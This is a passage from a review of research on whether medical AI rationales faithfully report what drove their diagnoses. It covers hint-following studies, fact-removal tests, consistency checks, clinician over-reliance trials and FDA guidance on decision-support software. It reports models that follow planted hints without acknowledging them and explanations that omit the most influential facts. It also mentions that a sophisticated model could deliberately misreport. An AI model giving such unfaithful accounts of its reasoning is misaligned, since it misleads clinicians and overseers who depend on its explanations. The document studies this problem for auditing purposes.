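*MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, used a wider range of hints, some closer to what happens in a clinic. The study included 14 hinted versions of each of 1,804 medical questions, using seven kinds of hint that each pointed to one of two options. One kind appealed to a clinical guideline, another presented the option as the user's suggestion, and another stated that the model had given this answer before. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses.

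They scored robustness and faithfulness separately. A model lost robustness points when it switched to the hinted option. Its faithfulness score was the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by another language model. (Their printed formula divides by all responses instead, which would give a model that never followed a hint a faithfulness score of zero. The published chart uses the more sensible version.)

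The two scores ranked the models differently. GPT-4o was about ten percentage points better than the open models at resisting hints, but it acknowledged only 20% to 30% of those it followed. QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, acknowledged up to 84%. A hospital that tested only for robustness would prefer GPT-4o and would not learn that it usually failed to acknowledge the hints it followed. Ji and colleagues also combine the two scores into one "safety" figure, which an auditor should avoid because a high robustness score can mask a low acknowledgement rate.

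The results also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged fewer than 10% of the hints that told them they had already given the answer, although these hints rarely changed their answers. Appeals to guidelines lowered both scores the least. This variation makes it hard to give a single rate at which a model acknowledges outside influence.

Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested only robustness. According to Afolabi and colleagues, the study replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the models had been matching familiar patterns. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because rejecting every option is harder than recognising the right one. Either way, a drop in accuracy can't show whether a rationale is faithful, because measuring accuracy doesn't involve the rationale.

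### Comparing a finding's effect with how often the model cites it

Researchers can also measure how much each fact already in a case influences the answer, without planting a hint. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* with 30 MedQA questions about patients. A helper model, GPT-4o, listed the facts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment. It then rewrote the question once for each fact, removing only that fact. The model under test answered every version 50 times.

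The effect of a fact is the distance between the model's answers with and without it:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

Here P(y) is the share of runs in which the model gives answer *y* to the original question, P′(y) is the share after the fact is removed, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If removing the fact makes no difference, the effect is 0. Suppose a system puts heart failure first in 80% of runs and embolism first in 20%, and deleting the triage entry changes these shares to 40% and 60%. The effect of the entry is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

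Matton and colleagues compared these effects with how often the model's explanations implied that each fact had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means the model cites facts in proportion to their influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals were wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), but all three scores were well below 1.

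One question illustrates a low score. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She is alert when she reaches the hospital, where she insists that she is fat and refuses food. The model has to choose her long-term treatment.

| Fact | Effect on Claude's answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
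| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Claude never mentioned the most influential fact. This is better evidence about clinical rationales than a planted hint, because the woman's mental state is an ordinary part of the case, but it comes from only one question, chosen as an illustration. The method also removes one fact at a time, so it can miss the influence that facts have together. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when facts are related and that the helper model made some mistakes.

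McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same score in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* to test whether a hospital could make a model more faithful by prompting it differently. They tried six ways of prompting three models, on only 20 medical questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 when it reasoned before answering and 0.06 when it answered first and explained afterwards. For Llama 8B, a much weaker model, explaining afterwards gave the highest score of all, 0.42.

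These differences are too uncertain to act on. Of the 18 medical scores, only two had a 90% interval entirely above zero, and both were for Llama 8B, which answered at most half of the questions correctly. McMillan and colleagues report that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises. The three models fit that pattern when the prompt contained no worked examples, but with three examples the most accurate model also had the highest faithfulness score.

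They also compared the Llama models before and after training to follow instructions. The trained versions scored higher, 0.22 against 0.08 for the larger model and 0.29 against 0.02 for the smaller, but the intervals again overlap heavily. The researchers suggest that part of the gain may come from steadier, shorter answers that are easier to score, rather than from more honest explanations.

### When the evidence is an image

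An AI that reads X-rays can describe an image convincingly even if the image didn't affect its answer. Zafar, Murali and Vashist test for this in *Beyond Accuracy* by replacing medical images with blank ones or with images from other cases. If the system describes fluid on the breathless woman's chest X-ray but gives the same diagnosis when the X-ray is replaced with a blank image, the fluid can't have decided the diagnosis.

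Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, altered both the text and the image in questions about chest X-rays. They scored six models' explanations on causal attribution (the measure closest to faithfulness), clinical fidelity, and whether they sounded suitably confident. Commercial models scored 25.0% on causal attribution and open ones 1.4%, even though some of the open models answered just as accurately. The gap on clinical fidelity was small, 36.1% against 31.7%. Four radiologists checked the automatic scoring and agreed with it fairly well on attribution but hardly at all on confidence, so the confidence score means little.

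Researchers can also alter the model's reasoning instead of the case. *Position, Not Provenance* (July 2026) describes a test of medical image models in which researchers changed one clinical detail in the reasoning a model had just written and checked whether the answer changed to match. It reports that the results depended mainly on how and where the researchers inserted the altered text. A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on the test's design, and an auditor should compare two systems only if both took exactly the same test.

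### Do similar patients get similar reasoning?

An auditor can generalize from a system's reasoning about one typical patient only if the system reasons the same way about similar patients. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tested for this consistency using 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked through each case under three different prompts. GPT-5.4 then converted the 750 reasoning traces into diagrams linking findings to the diagnoses they supported or counted against.

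A model's diagrams for two related cases, such as two lung cases, were about as similar (0.475 on average) as its diagrams for cases from different groups, such as a lung case and a skin case (0.472). If the model had a settled way of thinking about lung disease, its diagrams for the two lung cases should be more alike. When GPT-5.4 converted the same trace twice, the two diagrams had a similarity of 0.825, so the measure can detect a close match.

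The result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Most of the similarity score came from the general shape of the diagrams, and hardly any from the findings and diagnoses in them. The cases were also grouped broadly, mostly by organ system, and a good doctor would have little reason to cite the same findings for two cases in one group, such as a lung clot and scarred lungs. Patel had no doctors' reasoning for comparison. The clinical content overlapped slightly more within groups than between them, but both overlaps were close to zero.

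A system's rationales can be consistent without being faithful, because it could follow the triage entry for every patient and still write the same paragraph about ankles and BNP each time. The better test of consistency uses nearly identical patients who differ in one known way.

### Judgement analysis on a model

Judgement analysis, which Evans and colleagues used on general practitioners, does this systematically. It suits a language model better than it suited the doctors. It also solves the problem of redundant findings, because the cases contain the cues in every combination.

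Suppose an auditor chooses five cues that might affect whether a system orders a CT scan for the breathless woman. Each cue is either present or absent, so there are 32 versions of her record. The auditor runs each version 20 times, each time in a new session, and asks the system how likely it would be to order the scan, from 0 to 100. She fits a regression to the 640 answers. In separate sessions, she asks the system to divide 100 points among the five cues according to how much each affects its decision. The results might look like this.

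| Cue | Points the system gives it | Fitted change in likelihood of a scan | Share of total fitted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left calf more swollen than right | 35 | +24 | 40% |
| Recent knee replacement | 30 | +6 | 10% |
| Low blood oxygen | 20 | +12 | 20% |
| High BNP | 15 | −3 | 5% |
| "Heart failure" in the triage entry | 0 | −15 | 25% |

The last column shows the absolute value of each change divided by the sum of the absolute values, 60. The changes are comparable because every cue is present in exactly half of the cases.

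This system overstates the importance of the knee replacement and the BNP, and it doesn't report the triage entry. If the fitted likelihood is 20 when every cue is absent, it is 44 for the woman, who has all five. Without the triage entry it would be 59. If the hospital's software suggests a scan at 50 or above, it doesn't suggest one for her because of the nurse's two-word entry.

The correlation between the stated points and the fitted shares is only 0.23. If the auditor had left the triage entry off her list, the correlation would have been 0.71, and the system would have looked reasonably faithful. Her list therefore has to include things that shouldn't matter, such as the nurse's wording, the order of the findings or the patient's insurance, because the audit can't detect reliance on anything she leaves off.

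The auditor should also count how often each cue appears in the system's ordinary rationales, since those are what doctors will read. A system might report using the triage entry when asked directly but never mention it in a note. She should also check whether cues affect the answer in combination. If recent surgery affects the system only when the calf is swollen, an average weight of +6 would not show that, but the data from the 32 versions would. She should repeat the test with other patients, because weights fitted to one woman's record may not apply to a young man's.

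### Do the stated probabilities guide the decisions?

The regression in this example depends on a number that the system reports about itself. A system might report a 44% chance that it will order a scan and then order one every time. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check whether a model's stated probabilities match its behaviour.

GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout received brief descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. In one session, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, with no record of the first, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or gave no decision. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

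If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient, the decision should add no further information about who is ill. Suppose a system gives 100 breathless patients a 20% chance of embolism but orders scans for only half of them. If 30% of the scanned patients turn out to have a clot and 10% of the others, the system has used something that its 20% left out. In the notation that Yamin and colleagues use, a valid report requires

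a ⊥ θ | p

which means that the action *a* is independent of the patient's true condition θ among patients with the same stated probability *p*. The test doesn't require any assumption about how the model weighs a missed clot against an unnecessary scan.

Every model failed this test on every task, but the stronger models failed only slightly. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. A slight failure could have a harmless cause, such as rounding probabilities to the nearest 10%.

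The second requirement is that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Results were clearly consistent in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly inconsistent in only one, Llama on childhood fever.

Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model's report is true. Yamin and colleagues show that a model can pass the first test by giving random decisions and random probabilities, and note that neither test could rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model. It is safer for an audit to fit the regression to what the system does, such as the share of runs in which it orders the scan, and to treat its stated likelihood as a second measure.

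### Are doctors any more faithful?

Doctors and language models both claim to use more information than they do. The Plymouth doctors said they had used about ten cues when about four had a significant effect, and Claude cited vital signs in every explanation of a decision that the vital signs barely affected. But nobody seems to have given doctors and models the same test, so no one can say whose explanations are more faithful. The doctors' figures come from regressions over 130 patients, and Claude's come from removing one fact from one question.

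The 10% to 12% from the removal experiment would be an especially unfair basis for comparison. A good cardiologist would probably still diagnose heart failure without the breathless woman's BNP result, and nobody would accuse the cardiologist of making up reasons. The hint experiments also have no close human equivalent, though a medical student who found the answer printed under an exam question might well choose it and then write a respectable medical reason.

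In practice, an auditor can learn far more about a model than about a doctor. A doctor who sees the same patient twice, with and without two words in the triage entry, will recognize the case, but a model in a new session has no memory of the last version. The auditor can therefore run thousands of altered cases overnight, including versions of the exact record that worries her.

The results apply only to the model version tested. The commercial models in the hint experiment date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Newer models may follow fewer hints or mention more of the ones they follow. A hospital could never ask its doctors to keep repeating the same cases, but it can rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model to see whether the results still hold.

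### An unfaithful rationale can still be a good argument

One reply is that a doctor doesn't need to know what went on inside the system. Suppose the AI writes that the woman should have a CT scan because her left calf is swollen and she had a knee replacement three weeks ago. The doctor can look at the calf, find the operation in the chart and judge from her own knowledge whether those facts justify a scan. They do, even if the system chose the scan for an unrelated reason. Barez and colleagues agree that reasoning traces can help experts verify an answer and find mistakes. The review *Critique of impure reason* similarly argues that stated reasons let clinicians work out why a machine's suggestion differs from their own.

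The reply is right about individual claims, and we can calculate the gain from checking them without assuming that a rationale reports what produced the diagnosis. Suppose a system's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and a doctor finds a serious fault in 40% of the rationales for wrong diagnoses and 5% of the rationales for right ones. If she finds a fault, the chance that the diagnosis is right falls from 80% to 33%. If she finds none, it rises only to 86%. Checking is well worth doing, but a rationale that passes adds little confidence in the diagnosis.

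How much a doctor gains from reading an AI's rationales depends on how often its wrong diagnoses come with faulty arguments. A model that can argue fluently for any answer it reaches will produce fewer obvious faults. If the doctor found faults equally often in rationales for right and wrong diagnoses, reading them would not help her decide which diagnoses to trust.

A sound argument can also be one-sided. A doctor who checked every statement in the AI's original paragraph about heart failure would find no fault, but would still have to think of the knee operation herself.

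Faithfulness matters most when someone has to predict what the system will do with other patients. If the system relies on the swollen calf, the hospital should expect it to miss clots when nobody has examined the patient's legs. If it relies on the triage entry, the hospital could hide the entry until the system has given its first list of diagnoses. A rationale that cites the calf when the system relied on the entry would lead the hospital to fix the wrong problem, even if it helped the doctor who read it.

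## Do rationales help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

There is little evidence that they do. In most experiments, doctors diagnose better with an AI's help, and some kinds of explanation improve their diagnoses further, but these gains seem to come mainly from cases where the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, doctors who see its reasons accept its diagnosis about as often as doctors who see only the diagnosis, and with one explanation format they accepted it much more often.

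### Following and overriding

Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance: she loses a right diagnosis |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: she accepts a wrong diagnosis | Appropriate |

Clinicians' average accuracy can rise even as they follow more of an AI's wrong advice. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor sees either its diagnosis alone or the diagnosis with a persuasive rationale. For simplicity, assume that whenever she overrides wrong advice, she makes the right diagnosis.

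| | Diagnosis alone | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Rejects wrong advice (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Patients diagnosed correctly (of 100) | 68 | 78 |

The rationale raises her accuracy by ten points because she accepts more of the right advice, which is four times as common as the wrong advice. But she now follows wrong advice for 14 patients instead of 8. If she always followed the AI, she would be even more accurate, with 80 patients right, but she would catch none of its mistakes. A hospital that relies on her to catch those mistakes needs the figure in the second row.

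Doctors' agreement with the AI is just as ambiguous. In an early experiment with three doctors, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that a language model's explanations made the doctors significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown. It also found potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs, so some of the added agreement may have been misplaced.

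### Heatmaps that showed the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would let clinicians catch a faulty model, an idea regulators had encouraged. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

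The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the change from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%.

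| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the harm or slightly increased it. According to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, most of the harm was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

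The researchers had expected the fault to be obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example in which the heatmap for a pneumonia prediction highlights the bones, whose density reveals the patient's age, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both what a heatmap is for and what this one shows. They then have to work out for themselves that the prediction is worthless, because a heatmap contains no statement they could find to be false.

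A written reason such as "pneumonia is likely because she is over 80" would be much easier to reject than these heatmaps. But the heatmaps did show what had influenced the model, which a language model's rationale often leaves out. Doctors can therefore miss an AI's mistake even when its explanation is faithful.

Heatmaps may not add much when the model is sound, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

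### Radiologists and three kinds of output

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in their own words. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

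| | Diagnosis only | Differential list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

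Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The bottom row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the differential list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

Most of the 7.2 points came from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists followed correct advice in at least 72.6% of all answers in the step-by-step group (80% × 90.8%) and at most 67.6% in the diagnosis-only group (75% × 90.1%). This difference of at least five points arose partly because GPT-4 was right about one more case when it reasoned step by step. The format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format,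 step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

The differential list results are more worrying. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. If the breathless woman's doctor saw heart failure, pneumonia, asthma and two more diagnoses, each with a plausible sentence, the doctor might choose among the five and never think of a clot. R-IDEA rewards this format, so a rationale could get a higher score for using the layout that misled these readers most.

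The comparison is limited, though, because the wrong advice came from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were not all the same across formats. Some of the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been mistakes radiologists would have made anyway.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Some systems support their answers with links to guidelines and textbooks that the reader can check. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

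The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the questions that only the physician or only CORA got right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

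When a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The study doesn't establish that the source changed their minds, because every physician saw sources for every question and there was no comparison without them. Physicians who already doubted their answer may also have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

Trusting an answer with apparent support was also reasonable. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In the 219 disagreements in the table, physicians chose the right answer 141 times, but would have been right 171 times if they had always switched to CORA's answer. They missed 17 right answers by trusting CORA too much and 61 by trusting it too little.

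On those numbers, an individual physician might do best to defer more often. But if she always defers, the hospital can't count her review as protection against CORA's errors.

### Trials with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that experience reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

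Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The difference was 14 points after adjustment.

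The trial had no group without AI, so this difference does not isolate the effect of automation bias. Physicians given flawed advice may have scored lower partly because they did not receive good advice, and some may have made the same errors without AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows how much it can matter to include a comparison group that doesn't see the AI's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctor could see its suggested diagnoses and brief rationales in only some of them. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not.

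Most of that 55.8% may therefore be mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. The remaining 17 points were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses per consultation, and overall the assistant raised the share of lists that included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

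Evidence from real clinics is scarce. In a randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content. The result counts against wholesale copying, but physicians could occasionally follow a wrong suggestion without making their notes look different on average.

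### Answering before seeing the AI's diagnosis

A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. One group listed up to three diagnoses for each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their list. Their final lists included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They corrected 85 of their 178 wrong answers when GPT-5 suggested the right one, and abandoned only one of 69 right answers when its suggestion was wrong.

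That is the most favourable result in any of these trials, but it probably overstates how well the physicians resisted wrong advice. The 69 answers appear to be all the initially correct ones, including those where GPT-5 was also correct. An answer also counted as correct if any of its three diagnoses was correct, so a physician could add GPT-5's wrong diagnosis to her list without losing credit. The dermatology physicians also answered first, but they could give only one answer, and they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

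Doctors may also put less effort into a first answer if they know that help is coming and they can change it. In the nephrology trial, the AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial didn't measure how often either group rejected wrong advice, so answering first might still have helped physicians catch GPT-4's mistakes.

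Answering first created another problem in this trial, because the physicians pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample of these cases its diagnoses included all three of the physician's. When it wasn't given a physician's answer, the figure was 3%. If the breathless woman's doctor typed in "heart failure" and got "heart failure" back, the doctor might mistake the reply for an independent second opinion. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's opinion from the record alone and hiding it until the doctor has answered.

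GPT-4 also gave the physicians a summary of where it and they disagreed, with criticisms of both sides. Both groups scored higher than the 75% achieved with conventional resources. An earlier trial with the same cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant benefit from ordinary access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with access and 74% without. The summaries may explain the improvement in the later trial, but its physicians also had more experience with AI, and no group used the customised GPT-4 without the summaries. None of these trials isolated the effect of showing a doctor the evidence against the AI's suggestion, such as a note that heart failure doesn't explain why one of the breathless woman's calves is larger than the other.

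### Testing a rationale on its readers

Even a grounded, faithful and complete rationale can fail to stop a doctor from accepting a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors therefore has to test whether the rationale helps them do so. The test should use the clinicians who will work with the system, because other people may respond to the same text differently, as laypeople did in the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues.

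The main measure to report is the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject, with and without the rationale. In the radiology experiment, participants rejected about 70% of wrong advice when it came with step-by-step reasoning and between 69% and 75% when it came with little more than a diagnosis. Both groups should see the same advice, but in that experiment they did not. A third group without AI would show how often clinicians make the same mistakes on their own.

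The hospital also needs to report the share of correct AI advice that clinicians accept. Otherwise, rationales so poor that clinicians rejected all the advice would get a perfect score for catching mistakes.

Such a test needs many cases of wrong advice. Suppose doctors reject 60% of wrong advice without the rationale, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 350 decisions about wrong advice in each group, and more if each doctor judges several cases. The dermatology study had 48 decisions about wrong advice in which the physician had been right at first.

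If the AI is right nine times in ten, getting 350 wrong suggestions per group would take about 3,500 ordinary cases, so in practice the hospital would have to add cases where it knows the AI is wrong. It should add few enough that doctors don't become more suspicious than they would be at work. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build radiologists' trust in the system, and the radiologists then missed most of its errors.

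## What do regulators require of the reasons that diagnostic software gives?

No US, EU or UK rule described here requires anyone to test whether a diagnostic rationale reports what produced the diagnosis. US law does encourage explanation, because software can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets clinicians check its recommendations for themselves. That exemption assumes that clinicians who can read the reasons will not rely too much on the advice, but the experiments on wrong advice give this assumption little support.

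### Four criteria for an exemption

Software intended for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device in the US, which puts it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support (CDS), meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

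1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

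Software that advises patients directly can't qualify for the exemption. After a comment period, the government can also withdraw the exemption from a product that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction about time-critical decisions. The guidance isn't binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a company may satisfy the fourth criterion in another way.

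Whether software meets the first two criteria depends largely on the form in which it receives data. A single BNP result in the breathless woman's record is medical information, but FDA treats hourly readings of pulse and oxygen as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. Software can meet both criteria if it uses the radiologist's report of her chest X-ray, but not if it uses the X-ray itself.

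### Reviewing the basis

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. It should list the information the software needs and explain how to obtain it and why it is relevant. It should also describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

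All of that can be identical for every patient, but FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected data. For the breathless woman, it might note that nobody had recorded listening to her chest. Her knee operation is surely a relevant fact too, so the AI's original paragraph about heart failure would probably fall short. FDA also wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, and notes that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information they are given.

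One of FDA's examples comes close to requiring that software give faithful reasons. In it, a hypothetical product reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The company trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision isn't urgent, and the labelling explains the purpose, users and outputs. FDA would still regulate it as a device, for three reasons. The clinician can't tell which information from the record the software considers. She isn't told how independent the validation data were, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. She also can't understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

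Read literally, the last reason rules out a rationale that credits the ankles and the BNP when the triage entry determined the diagnosis. But FDA doesn't recommend any test of whether the variables a company discloses are the ones that influenced the output, and evidently expects the company to know.

### When one diagnosis is enough

In its 2022 guidance, FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, according to the law firm Covington. Critics objected that this forced developers to list alternatives even when only one option was sensible. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute, so such software is still legally a device.

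One of FDA's examples is a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A blood clot is a plausible cause of breathlessness three weeks after a knee replacement, so an AI that offered only heart failure for such a patient shouldn't benefit from this policy.

The software determines when to offer a single diagnosis, and the doctor can't tell from the output whether the alternatives really are improbable or the software has missed one. Covington notes that FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. Requiring lists again wouldn't clearly be safer, because the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists were the ones who most often followed its wrong advice.

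### An emergency counts against exemption

FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It connects this concern to automation bias, which it divides into following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It says urgency makes the bias worse, and the only work it cites on the subject is a 2004 conference paper. In 2022 FDA had placed this limit under the third criterion, and critics complained, according to Covington, that the statute contained no such condition. Moving the limit to the fourth criterion gives it a stronger legal basis but changes little in practice.

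The table applies the criteria to the system that read the breathless woman's record.

| Criterion | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Yes, if it uses only written findings and single test results |
| Medical information | Yes |
| Recommendations to a professional | Yes for a list of diagnoses; doubtful for heart failure alone |
| Independent review of the basis | Probably not, because an embolism can kill within hours |

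Two of FDA's examples of devices are fairly similar to the woman's system. One detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis from the patient's information and alerts a clinician. The other checks ECG reports and blood results for a possible heart attack. But both look for an emergency, whereas the woman's system answers a general question about what is wrong with her. FDA hasn't defined "time-critical", as Covington points out, so a company could argue that most patients in an emergency department can wait a few minutes while a doctor reads the software's reasons.

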